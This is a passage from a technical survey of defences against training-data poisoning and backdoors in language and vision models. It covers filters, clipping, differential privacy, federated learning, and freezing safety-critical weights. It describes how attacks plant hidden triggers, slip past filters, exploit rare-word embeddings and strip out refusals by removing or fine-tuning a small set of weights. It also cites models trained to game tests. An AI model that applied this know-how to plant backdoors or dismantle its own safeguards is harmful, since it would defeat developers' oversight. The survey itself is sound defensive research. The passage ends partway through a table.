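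Scores meant to measure quality were no better at separating the poison from real pages. The service's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb text, so a perplexity filter would score the poison as more normal than the real pages. Zhang and colleagues also asked six language models to find the defects that people had found. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the people agreed with one another at 0.92.

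The same pipelines did little against three published poisoning attacks, on film reviews, code completion and the training of chat models. In every comparison, the pipelines kept poisoned examples and their clean originals at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. The poisoned film reviews contained a rare trigger word, the kind of odd text that filters can catch. A perplexity filter removed some of these reviews, but the published pipelines do not include one.

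Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl, the public archive from which many developers take their web text, stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain and hundreds of pages from two sites that trap crawlers in endless generated nonsense. One page from such a site is in the released FineWeb dataset. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on this text, so its effect on a model is unknown. Companies' private pipelines may also be stricter than the public ones.

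### Looking for patterns that poisoned examples share

The best evidence in favour of filtering comes from models that learn from images paired with text. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present a filter of the same name. They accept that each poisoned pair may look normal, but argue that a small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if the examples push it in the same direction, and that this shared influence usually leaves a pattern in the data. Koh and colleagues' attacks on classifiers had escaped detection by grouping similar examples together, and TraceGuard searches for signs of such coordination.

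It computes six features for every image-text pair using ready-made models, so the defender doesn't have to train on the suspect data. One of them compares an example's text with the texts of similar images:

$$S_{x\to y}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \langle e_y(y_i),\, e_y(y_j)\rangle$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of the $k = 10$ images most like image $i$, and $\langle e_y(y_i), e_y(y_j)\rangle$ is the similarity between the embeddings of two texts. If somebody pairs a photograph of a stop sign with a sentence about speed limits, the ten most similar photographs will mostly have texts about stop signs, so the score is low. Other features measure how often a phrase recurs across the collection and whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its neighbours better.

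A rare valid example may also look extreme on one feature, so TraceGuard looks for agreement. It combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place an example in the top 10%. It then has to decide how much to remove without knowing the poisoned share. For each candidate share $p$, it takes the top $p$ of the most suitable ranking and computes the contrast $c$, which is the average count inside that group minus the average count outside it. It chooses the $p$ that maximises

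$$p\,(c - 2)$$

among groups with a contrast of at least 1. Suppose that the top 5% have a contrast of 4, the top 10% a contrast of 3.5 and the top 20% a contrast of 2.4. The values are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.08, so TraceGuard starts with the top 10%. It then looks for uncommon phrases that recur within this group, which can lead it to poisoned examples further down the ranking and clear unrelated ones that were in the group by accident.

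Across 19 combinations of attack and dataset, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples, and never less than 90%. It also removed an average of 5.4% of the clean ones. The filter with the next highest detection rate uses a vision-language model to check whether image and text agree. It detected 46.9% of the poisoned examples on average and removed 23% of the clean ones. After training on the data filtered by TraceGuard, the attack success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases and at most 10% in 17.

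Removing the same number of examples at random did not help, so the benefit came from which examples were removed. In five further tests, Li, Xiao and colleagues weakened the attacks while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. The features separated poison from clean data less well when the attack was weaker. This supports the premise that poisoned examples must differ from clean ones to have an effect, as long as differences in how examples relate to one another count.

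Detecting most of the poisoned examples did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of them in a test against the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all of them lowered the success rate to 1.6%. The remaining 9% were therefore enough for the attack to succeed, as a few hundred documents were in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

TraceGuard needs the whole dataset at once, a second kind of data to compare with the first (such as images alongside text), and poison that shares a pattern its features can measure. In a test that varied the poisoned share, it missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. The poisoned share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model was about 30,000 times smaller than 5%, and that data contained only text. Running TraceGuard on web text would therefore require different features and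 much greater sensitivity.

It also always selects some group for removal, even when the dataset is clean. It discarded 5% to 10% of the examples in poison-free datasets from a single source and 20% of those in one that combined several sources, which would leave people with many clean examples to review.

Li, Xiao and colleagues tested TraceGuard against attackers who knew exactly how it works. For one attack, changing both images and wording reduced the detection rate to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%. For another, varying the wording reduced the detection rate from 100% to 13% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Evading detection can therefore weaken an attack, as Paudice and colleagues had found with classifiers, but attackers can sometimes still benefit from it.

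### Examples that are harmless one at a time

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models often screen each example separately. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, show that such screening has a basic limit, because individually harmless examples can together teach a model something harmful. Their experiments covered only multiple-choice questions, and they designed the attacks only to evade filters that check single examples.

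Draganov and colleagues later rebuilt two of these attacks with harmless questions and mixed 1,035 of the resulting attack examples with 1,035 ordinary ones. A judge that knew how the attack worked removed every attack example and kept every ordinary one. The attack examples were therefore distinguishable from clean data, but the judge needed information that a defender would rarely have before discovering the attack. A defender without it would have to look for patterns across many examples, and Davies and colleagues point out that this is especially hard in pre-training, where there are far too many possible groups of documents to inspect.

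In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues likewise report that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Training a small test model on each suspicious batch and checking how it behaves may not solve the problem. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this test can wrongly clear a poisoned batch, because some poison has no visible effect alone but creates a backdoor when combined with similar clean data.

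Clarke and colleagues base their main experiment on the fact that a language model can pass a habit to a copy of itself through data that seem unrelated to the habit. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for requests that mentioned other names or none, the copy answered in German to 72% of the test questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

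Longer training does not explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. The effect also does not require a model to copy itself. Clarke and colleagues poisoned a small network that reads handwritten digits with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. Without further clean images of these digits, the patch made the network read 9.8% of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as a 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

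The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which a model games the test for a task, each with an instruction to do so. A model fine-tuned only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, not much more than the original model's 4.3%. The rate rose to 15.7% when the examples made up 20% of a dataset and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed near that of the original model.

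Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data settle an ambiguity. If every list of numbers comes with the name Michael, the model can't tell whether the German habit belongs to the name or to the task of writing number lists. Training tends to attach it to the task, which is the more prominent feature, so the habit doesn't show in conversation. Lists that lack both the name and the habit rule out the task, leaving only the name. They express this in a simple regression model, where $L$ is the fraction of the habit that appears when somebody uses the trigger in conversation:

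$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is to attach the habit to the task and to the trigger through training. If we use the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises $L$ to 0.76.

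In this formula, removing poison always helps, but a mediocre filter helps little. A filter that catches half of the 5,000 poisoned examples and removes no clean ones lowers $L$ from 0.76 to 0.62, while one that catches 90% lowers it to 0.25. The formula is only a rough guide, since it doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes worked without clean data. The language experiments covered only fine-tuning on two small models, so nobody knows yet whether the effect occurs in pre-training. For fine-tuning data, the safer test is to train on the suspicious batch together with the clean data it will join, and to include the batch's distinctive names and instructions in the test questions.

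## Limits on the size of a weight update

A filter has to decide which examples are bad, and an attacker who knows how it decides can often get past it. A developer can instead accept every example and limit how far any of them can move the weights. The usual way to do this is clipping, the same operation that guards training against extreme gradients. For a gradient $g$ of finite length $\|g\|$ and a limit $c$, the clipped gradient is

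$$\bar g = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right)$$

If gradient length is limited to 5, a gradient of length 2 stays the same, while one of length 50 is scaled down to length 5 and keeps its direction.

### Clipping by batch, example or participant

A program can clip the average gradient of a whole batch or clip each example's gradient before averaging, and the two methods can move a weight in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the model is $wx$, the true rule is $y = 2x$, and someone typed 80 instead of 8 in the batch. If the weight is now 2.5, training should lower it. The three correct examples have gradients of 1, 4 and 9, the faulty one has a gradient of −560, and the average is −136.5. Clipping this average to a length of 10 gives −10, which moves the weight from 2.5 to 2.6 at a learning rate of 0.01. The step is short, but it goes the wrong way because the faulty example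 still outweighs the others. If the program clips each gradient to 10 before averaging, the four gradients are 1, 4, 9 and −10. Their average is 1, and the weight moves to 2.49.

Ordinary training uses clipping mainly for stability, and clipping the averaged gradient is usually enough for this, as Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) remark in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Clipping each example's gradient before averaging is slower and harder to implement. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to privacy-preserving training, many software libraries give no easy access to these gradients, and computing them is the slowest part of the method.

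In federated learning, many parties (phones or hospitals, for example) train copies of a model on their own data and send only their weight changes to a server, which averages them. The server never sees the examples, so it clips each participant's whole update. Without this limit, one attacker among 30 equally weighted participants could take over the model by multiplying a malicious change by 30 to cancel the effect of averaging. The limit prevents this, but it applies to each participant separately, so someone who controls five participants gets five times the allowance.

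### Speed and distance

Limiting the size of each step bounds how fast the weights move but not how far they go. A thousand steps of length 0.01 move the weights by 10 if they all point in the same direction, but typically by only $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.3$ if their directions are random, because random steps mostly cancel out. Step limits therefore work much better against scattered errors than against an attacker whose examples all push the weights in the same direction.

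Clipping gradients may not limit how fast the weights change. The optimiser AdamW scales each update by dividing by the typical size of recent gradients, so if clipping halves every gradient, the updates hardly change. For a firm limit, the program has to clip the update itself, after the optimiser computes it.

To limit distance, the developer keeps a trusted checkpoint $\theta_0$ and applies the clipping formula to the total change since then. After every step, the program sets

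$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_0 + (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{R}{\|\theta - \theta_0\|}\right)$$

so the weights never end up more than $R$ from the checkpoint, however long training lasts. The cap restricts useful learning as well, and it needs a checkpoint that really is clean. If the developer adopts a new checkpoint every week, the cap becomes a speed limit again, because 52 weekly moves of length $R$ can add up to $52R$. A short distance may also be all that an attacker needs. In the toy model $wx + vt$, changing $v$ alone creates a backdoor.

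A server can reject an oversized update instead of clipping it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that the two rules are equivalent if the attacker knows the threshold, since the attacker will then always stay below it. But if a broken machine sends a huge random update, rejection removes it, whereas clipping only shortens it to the maximum length. If an honest participant sends an unusually large update, clipping keeps its direction, while rejection discards the whole update.

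Regularisation, which adds a penalty such as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, resembles a soft distance cap centred on zero. A stronger penalty can make a model more vulnerable, as the tests on classifiers showed. Koh and colleagues prepared their attacks for a penalty of $\lambda = 0.09$ and let the defender use any value from 0.009 to 0.9. At the weakest setting, with the centroid filter in place, the error stayed below 10% under one attack but still reached 22% under another. Koh and colleagues suggest that defenders might want to regularise less than they otherwise would.

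Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that studies which fix $\lambda$ in advance are too pessimistic. In their experiments, the defender chose the $\lambda$ that gave the best results on a small trusted dataset. The chosen value rose as the attacker added more poison, which reduced the damage to both linear classifiers and neural networks. They caution that their results are not directly comparable with those of Koh and colleagues, because the two groups assumed different attackers. A developer without trusted data has little basis for choosing $\lambda$, $c$ or $R$.

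### What clipping and noise guarantee together

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any single training example. A model can only reveal little about an example if the example had little effect on it, so the guarantee also limits poisoning. The standard training method clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\cdot\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bar g_i + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2c^2I)$$

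Here $z$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma c$ in each weight. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), clipping stops any one record from dominating the update, and the noise masks each record's remaining contribution.

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ by one example, and let $S$ be any set of possible trained models, such as all those that obey a certain trigger. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such choice,

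$$\Pr[\text{training on } D' \text{ gives a model in } S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{training on } D \text{ gives a model in } S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means one example can hardly change the odds of any outcome. Unlike a step limit, the guarantee covers all of training, because the developer adds up the privacy loss from every step. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, training for 10,000 steps, each on 1% of the data, with $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.26.

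The guarantee needs no assumption about what poison looks like, but it weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. If $\delta$ is zero, $k$ poisoned examples can multiply the probability that training produces a model with the attacker's behaviour by up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and training on clean data would produce such a model once in 1,000 runs, 10 poisoned examples could raise the rate to at most about 2.7 in 1,000. With 70, the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the attacker.

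| Poisoned examples | Highest probability that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 70 or more | 100% |

With an $\varepsilon$ of 1.26, the bound reaches 100% with only six poisoned examples. Keeping it near 1% against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.01, and therefore far more noise.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a similar result for attackers who want to get close to a goal. Let $J$ be the attacker's expected cost, for example the squared distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants. If $\delta$ is zero, changing $k$ examples can reduce this cost to no less than $e^{-k\varepsilon}J$. To divide it by $\tau$, the attacker must therefore change at least

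$$k \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln \tau$$

examples. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, reducing the cost to a tenth takes at least 24. If $\delta$ is above zero, the protection is weaker, and the theorem no longer rules out that a limited number of changes could bring the cost all the way to zero.

These guarantees are worst-case limits, so an attack may fail even when they don't rule it out. Ma, Zhu and Hsu designed attacks on two kinds of differentially private training. The attacks worked once the attacker could change enough examples, but they did less damage than the theoretical limit. Private training may be safer than the theorem implies, or better attacks may exist.

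### Gradient shaping

Clipping and noise can help even at settings too weak for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients tend to point in a different direction. Gradient shaping is their term for any method that reduces these differences during training, and they used differentially private training, an existing method, to do it. In one measurement, on images with a small white patch, the differences faded as the network learned to respond to the patch, so clipping would restrain such poison mainly early in training.

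One study tested indiscriminate poisoning on a linear classifier that distinguishes dresses from coats, with poison equal to 40% of the clean data. Random wrong labels reduced the undefended model's accuracy by 2.8%, and clipping limited the drop to 1.1%. The stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues reduced accuracy by 17.8% without clipping and by 21.7% with a tight clipping limit. Looser limits and added noise didn't help either.

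The 4,320 poisoned examples in the stronger attack were copies of only three images, and 3,970 of them showed the same coat. Hong and colleagues consider such poison unrealistic, and a simple check for duplicates would find it. But the attack shows why limiting each example's gradient is a weak defence against coordinated poison. Thousands of identical examples push the weights in the same direction, so their combined effect can stay large even when each gradient is small.

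Clipping did much better against a targeted attack that planted a single, correctly labelled example while the developer was retraining a model. On a linear model of customers' purchases, the attack success rate fell from 46.6% to 9.3%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On a small network for clothing images, the success rate fell to 1.3%, and the network lost 4% of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 50% to 21%, but clipping alone reduced accuracy by 48%. Adding noise gave about the same protection and reduced accuracy by 15%.

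When the attacker could plant several examples in the purchase data, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time at every limit. Tightening the limit 80-fold, from 8 to 0.1, raised the average number of poisoned examples needed only about fivefold, from 1.08 to 5.43. Strong noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but it also cut the model's accuracy by three-quarters. Noise helps because it keeps the poisoned gradients from pointing in the same direction, but training adds just as much noise to clean gradients, which shrink as the model learns.

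Some of the protection remained after training with the defence ended. Hong and colleagues trained a model with clipping and noise, then retrained it on poisoned data without either. A single poisoned example succeeded in 17% of cases, compared with 47% for a model that never had the defence. Attacks that could use several poisoned examples still always succeeded, but they needed an average of 3.5 examples instead of 1.8.

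### Limits on participants in federated learning

Attackers in federated learning have more freedom because they can write the update directly, without having to work through training examples. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) tested a backdoor against clipping and noise applied to each participant's update. The backdoor remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round. Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

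Sun and colleagues were more optimistic. They trained a network to read digits written by 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. One participant was always an attacker, who wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s and kept every update within the server's length limit. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 was not enough by itself, but adding a little noise helped. They acknowledge that an attacker might do better by planning over many rounds or by directly computing the most harmful update the limit allows.

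Limiting updates worked less well on text. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), backdoors in a model of Reddit comments worked 60% to 70% of the time under a limit of 10 on update size. They worked 43% to 55% of the time under a stricter method based on differential privacy.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a limit on update size against a worst-case attacker that knew the limit and all the honest updates in each round. An image classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants, one of them malicious. The attacker scaled every malicious update to exactly the permitted length. The attack success rate was 90.5%, compared with 99.6% without any defence, and the model's accuracy on ordinary images was 87.9%. The paper found that one such attacker could defeat any limit loose enough for the model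 to learn properly. A much tighter limit would stop the attack but greatly reduce accuracy.

They argue that norm limits and outlier filters work against updates that differ greatly from the honest ones, but that smaller differences require a different kind of defence. Their defence fine-tunes the averaged model on 2,000 trusted images, 4% of the total, which tends to erase weakly planted backdoors. A single attacker defeated this fine-tuning when the server used it alone, but the attack needed four of the 20 participants when the server added a norm limit. Three combinations of fine-tuning with methods that look for unusual updates kept the backdoor's success rate below 50% even against eight attackers. The backdoor still worked on 14% to 36% of the test inputs, and accuracy fell to between 75% and 80%.

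A single limit for all participants is harder to set when honest participants have very different data, because their updates then differ too. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, compared eight ways of combining updates under five attacks meant to ruin the model's overall performance. Their own method, which clips updates automatically, resisted most of the attacks when participants had similar data. All eight methods did much worse when the data differed, and some failed even without an attacker. Participants from small groups are likely to suffer most.

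A norm limit also does not restrict which weights an update changes. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) studies a backdoor in a model that sorts news articles by subject. Language models store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word. The attacker planted the backdoor by changing only the embeddings of a few very rare words. Honest participants almost never use these words, so their updates do not undo the change, as with the weight $v$ in the toy model. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, honest participants could hold correctly labelled copies of the digits under attack, which may partly explain why a limit worked there.

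Only 1% of the participants were attackers. The tightest limit that did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text left the backdoor almost as strong as it was without a limit. Tighter limits weakened the backdoor but also made the model worse at its main task. The backdoor still worked about 75% of the time with enough added noise to interfere noticeably with that task.

A much better defence was for the server to take the median of the participants' changes to each embedding weight, instead of the average. Most participants hardly change the embedding of a rare word, so the median change is close to zero and the attacker's large change has no effect. Using the median made training take four to five times as long, and the backdoor became noticeably stronger when attackers made up 20% of the participants.

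## Limits on changes to safety-critical weights

A limit on the size of the whole update applies to all weights alike, so it holds back useful learning along with harmful learning. Restricting changes to only those weights that support safe behaviour would hold back less useful learning, provided that safe behaviour depends on particular weights that the defender can identify, harmful training has to change those weights, and useful training does not. The defender must also control the training. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can impose such limits, but someone who downloads a model's weights can train the model without them.

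### Finding the weights

One way to find safety-critical weights is to score every weight on examples of safe behaviour. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight $w$ of the model Llama-2-7B-chat by

$$I(w) = \text{average of } \left| w \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} \right|$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on its own refusals of 420 harmful instructions. The product estimates how much the loss would change if $w$ became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 4 scores 2, while a weight of 10 with a gradient of 0.1 scores only 1.

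Many weights that matter for refusals also matter for other tasks. When Wei and colleagues set the weights that scored highest for refusals to zero, the refusals disappeared, but average accuracy on six general tests also fell from 58% to about 35%. They therefore computed a second score on ordinary instructions and answers, and excluded every weight that ranked high on both. Setting the remaining weights to zero, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 90% and kept average accuracy above 50%.

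This is good evidence that refusals depend on a small set of weights, partly because the test removed the weights instead of just looking for information in them. More than half of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the units that move information between words) could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the most accurate heads disabled refusals less effectively than removing the weights on the list.

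The other common approach compares two versions of a model. Developers of open models often publish both a base model, which only predicts text, and an aligned model, which they have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each layer, subtracting one from the other gives

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

which needs no safety data and takes little computation. However, $V$ contains everything the model learned between the two versions, including how to hold a conversation.

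Researchers disagree about how far safety can be separated from a model's other behaviour. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that the directions in weight space that strongly affect safety amplify both useful and harmful behaviour, and that useful and harmful prompts activate overlapping regions inside the model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports the opposite for models that acquire their safety training through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. On a scale where zero means no overlap, the similarity between the safety update and the model's main directions was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 when safety training could change every weight.

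Both results can be right, because the amount of overlap may depend on how the developer trained the model to be safe. A developer who plans to limit changes to the safety weights later could therefore choose a training method that keeps the overlap small. But a small overlap with the weights behind the model's existing abilities doesn't guarantee a small overlap with the weights it will need to learn from a customer's data.

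### What freezing achieves

If fine-tuning can weaken refusals only by changing the safety-critical weights, freezing those weights should preserve refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on a few examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. Fine-tuning on such examples can weaken refusals even though the examples are harmless. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning with different shares of the weights frozen, starting with those most important to safety.

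| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against ten training examples. Against a hundred, freezing almost half the model made no difference, and freezing two-thirds lowered the rate by only five points. Wei and colleagues hypothesize that training creates other routes through the network that bypass the original safety mechanism, but they did not trace any such route. The result is still strong evidence against the premise that harmful training must change the identified weights.

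An importance score can miss a weight that training could later change to stop refusals. Suppose a model refuses whenever $5a + 0b$ exceeds 2, where $a$ and $b$ are internal signals that both equal 1 on a harmful request. The second weight is zero, so its score $|w \cdot \partial\ell/\partial w|$ is also zero and it stays unfrozen. Training can then lower it to −4, which reduces the total to 1 and ends the refusals even though the 5 is frozen.

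Freezing worked better in later experiments. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* reports attack success rates for a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, averaged over direct requests and three ways of disguising them. The rate was 54% after ordinary fine-tuning, 34% with 10% of the weights frozen, and 18% with 50% frozen.

The same work proposes WSR-Tune, which first changes the coordinates in which the weights are expressed. Suppose safety depends on the sum of two weights and a new task depends on their difference. Freezing one weight doesn't protect the sum, because training can still change the other, and freezing both prevents the model from learning the task. Training the sum and the difference as two separate numbers makes it possible to freeze the sum and leave the difference free. WSR-Tune derives its coordinates from the model's internal activations on harmful prompts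 paired with refusals. It then freezes the coordinates with the largest gradients on those examples. Because it scores coordinates by gradient alone, one whose value is zero can still rank high.

Plain fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-chat on school mathematics left an attack success rate of 20.8%. Freezing important weights in the original coordinates reduced it to 9.2%, and WSR-Tune, which uses new coordinates, reduced it to 6.9%. Mathematics accuracy was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0% respectively. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from choosing the weights by importance, with a smaller gain from the new coordinates. Freezing 1% of the coordinates worked about as well as freezing 10%.

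Choosing the weights badly can be worse than doing nothing. SN-Tune, an earlier method that freezes safety-critical neurons, left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an attack success rate of 54%, compared with 9% after plain fine-tuning, and it also did worse than plain fine-tuning on the five other chat models tested. (Each method had its own learning rate, which may account for part of the gap.)

These later tests fine-tuned models on ordinary mathematics, medical and science questions. Alpaca is also harmless, but it trains a model to comply with requests of every kind, which may weaken refusals more directly than mathematics does. Freezing may therefore protect adequately against accidental damage from a narrow task but fail against data that train a model to comply.

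Another response to Wei and colleagues' finding is to make the model's refusals depend less on a small number of weights. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually switch off a model's safety-critical neurons while training it to prefer refusals, which forces other parts of the network to take over. Attackers then had little success, even when they removed three times as many neurons as they needed to break the original model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude harmful fine-tuning from the attacks they consider, so it is unknown whether the more distributed refusals also survive further training.

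### Penalties on important weights

Freezing is all or nothing. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that researchers first developed to stop networks forgetting old tasks, lets every weight move but charges more for moving the important ones. It adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

Here $\theta_{0,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ before fine-tuning, $F_i$ is its importance, usually the average of its squared gradient, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Suppose two weights have importances of 9 and 1, and a task needs their changes to add up to 1. The penalty is smallest when the first weight moves by 0.1 and the second by 0.9, so most of the learning happens in the less important weight. The same applies to harmful learning, so the penalty can encourage the detours that Wei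 and colleagues suspect.

The choice of data for $F_i$ is easy to get wrong. In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) use a version of this penalty in their method, AlignGuard-LoRA. They compute importance from the loss on the new task, which appears to measure what matters to that task rather than to safety. To justify this, they cite a test in which even small changes along the most important directions made the model refuse fewer harmful prompts. Their method, which also includes penalties to keep the safety and task updates apart, reduced the loss of safe behaviour by up to 50%. A defender who has examples of refusals can compute $F_i$ on those instead.

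### Projection: Safe LoRA and AsFT

Safe LoRA leaves training alone and corrects the result. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the weight difference $V$ and treat the directions it covers as the safe ones. For each layer, they project the finished LoRA update $\Delta W$ onto those directions:

$$\hat C\,\Delta W, \qquad \hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

They then measure the cosine similarity between the update and its projection. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, they replace the update with the projection. Otherwise, they keep the original update. Suppose the safe directions lie along the first axis and the update is (3, 4). Its projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. With $\tau = 0.7$ the update becomes (3, 0), but with $\tau = 0.5$ it stays (3, 4).

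The exact formula has two weaknesses. If $V$ is square and invertible, $\hat C$ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. The similarity test also doesn't distinguish an update along $V$ from one in the opposite direction. An update equal to $-V$ would turn the aligned model back into the unaligned one, but its similarity would be 1, so it would be left unchanged.

In practice, Hsu and colleagues mostly use a shortcut, $C = VV^\top/\|V\|_F$, where $\|V\|_F$ is the overall size of $V$. It is about 250 times faster to compute and favours the directions in which alignment training changed the weights most. After Llama-2-7B-chat had trained on 100 purely harmful examples, Safe LoRA with the shortcut brought its harmfulness to 1.06 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, compared with 1.18 for the exact formula. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning doesn't usually move the weights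 back along $V$, though an attacker who knew the defence might try to do this.

*CSULoRA* (2026) softens the correction. It keeps just enough directions to account for 95% of the squared size of $V$, which avoids the identity-matrix problem. It then shrinks the part of the update outside those directions instead of deleting it, so (3, 4) might become (3, 2).

AsFT applies a similar idea during training by penalising updates that stray from the alignment direction at each step. Its effects on safety and accuracy vary widely between experiments. In the tests of WSR-Tune, AsFT reduced attack success on Llama-2-7B-chat from 20.8% to 5.3%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 41% to 20%. On Gemma-2-9B it hardly improved safety and lowered accuracy by 33 points, while on Qwen-2.5-7B it raised accuracy by four points and left safety unchanged.

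### Constraining activations as well

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that guarding weights alone leaves a gap. A layer with weights $W_0$ and input $h_0$ computes $f(W_0h_0)$. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta W$ and the input by $\Delta h$, the output changes by approximately

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot\left(W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0\right)$$

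where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Freezing the layer removes only the second term. The first remains, because earlier layers can still change what the frozen layer receives. (If every weight were frozen, the input could not change either, so the argument applies to defences that leave some weights free.) Penalising changes in activations has the reverse problem: it covers only the prompts used for the penalty, and the weights may still produce different outputs on others.

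Their method, CWAC, therefore constrains both weights and activations. It records the inputs $X$ that a layer receives while the model refuses harmful prompts, and allows only weight updates for which $\Delta W X \approx 0$, so that the layer's outputs on those inputs barely change. To constrain activations, CWAC uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits them into many features, only a few of which are active at once. CWAC selects features tied to refusals and, at every step, penalises any change in them on a batch of harmful prompts.

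Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on each of three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, sorting news articles by subject, and solving school mathematics problems. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. The table shows averages over the three tasks.

| Model | Harmful score: plain / AsFT / CWAC | Task accuracy: plain / AsFT / CWAC |
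|---|---|---|
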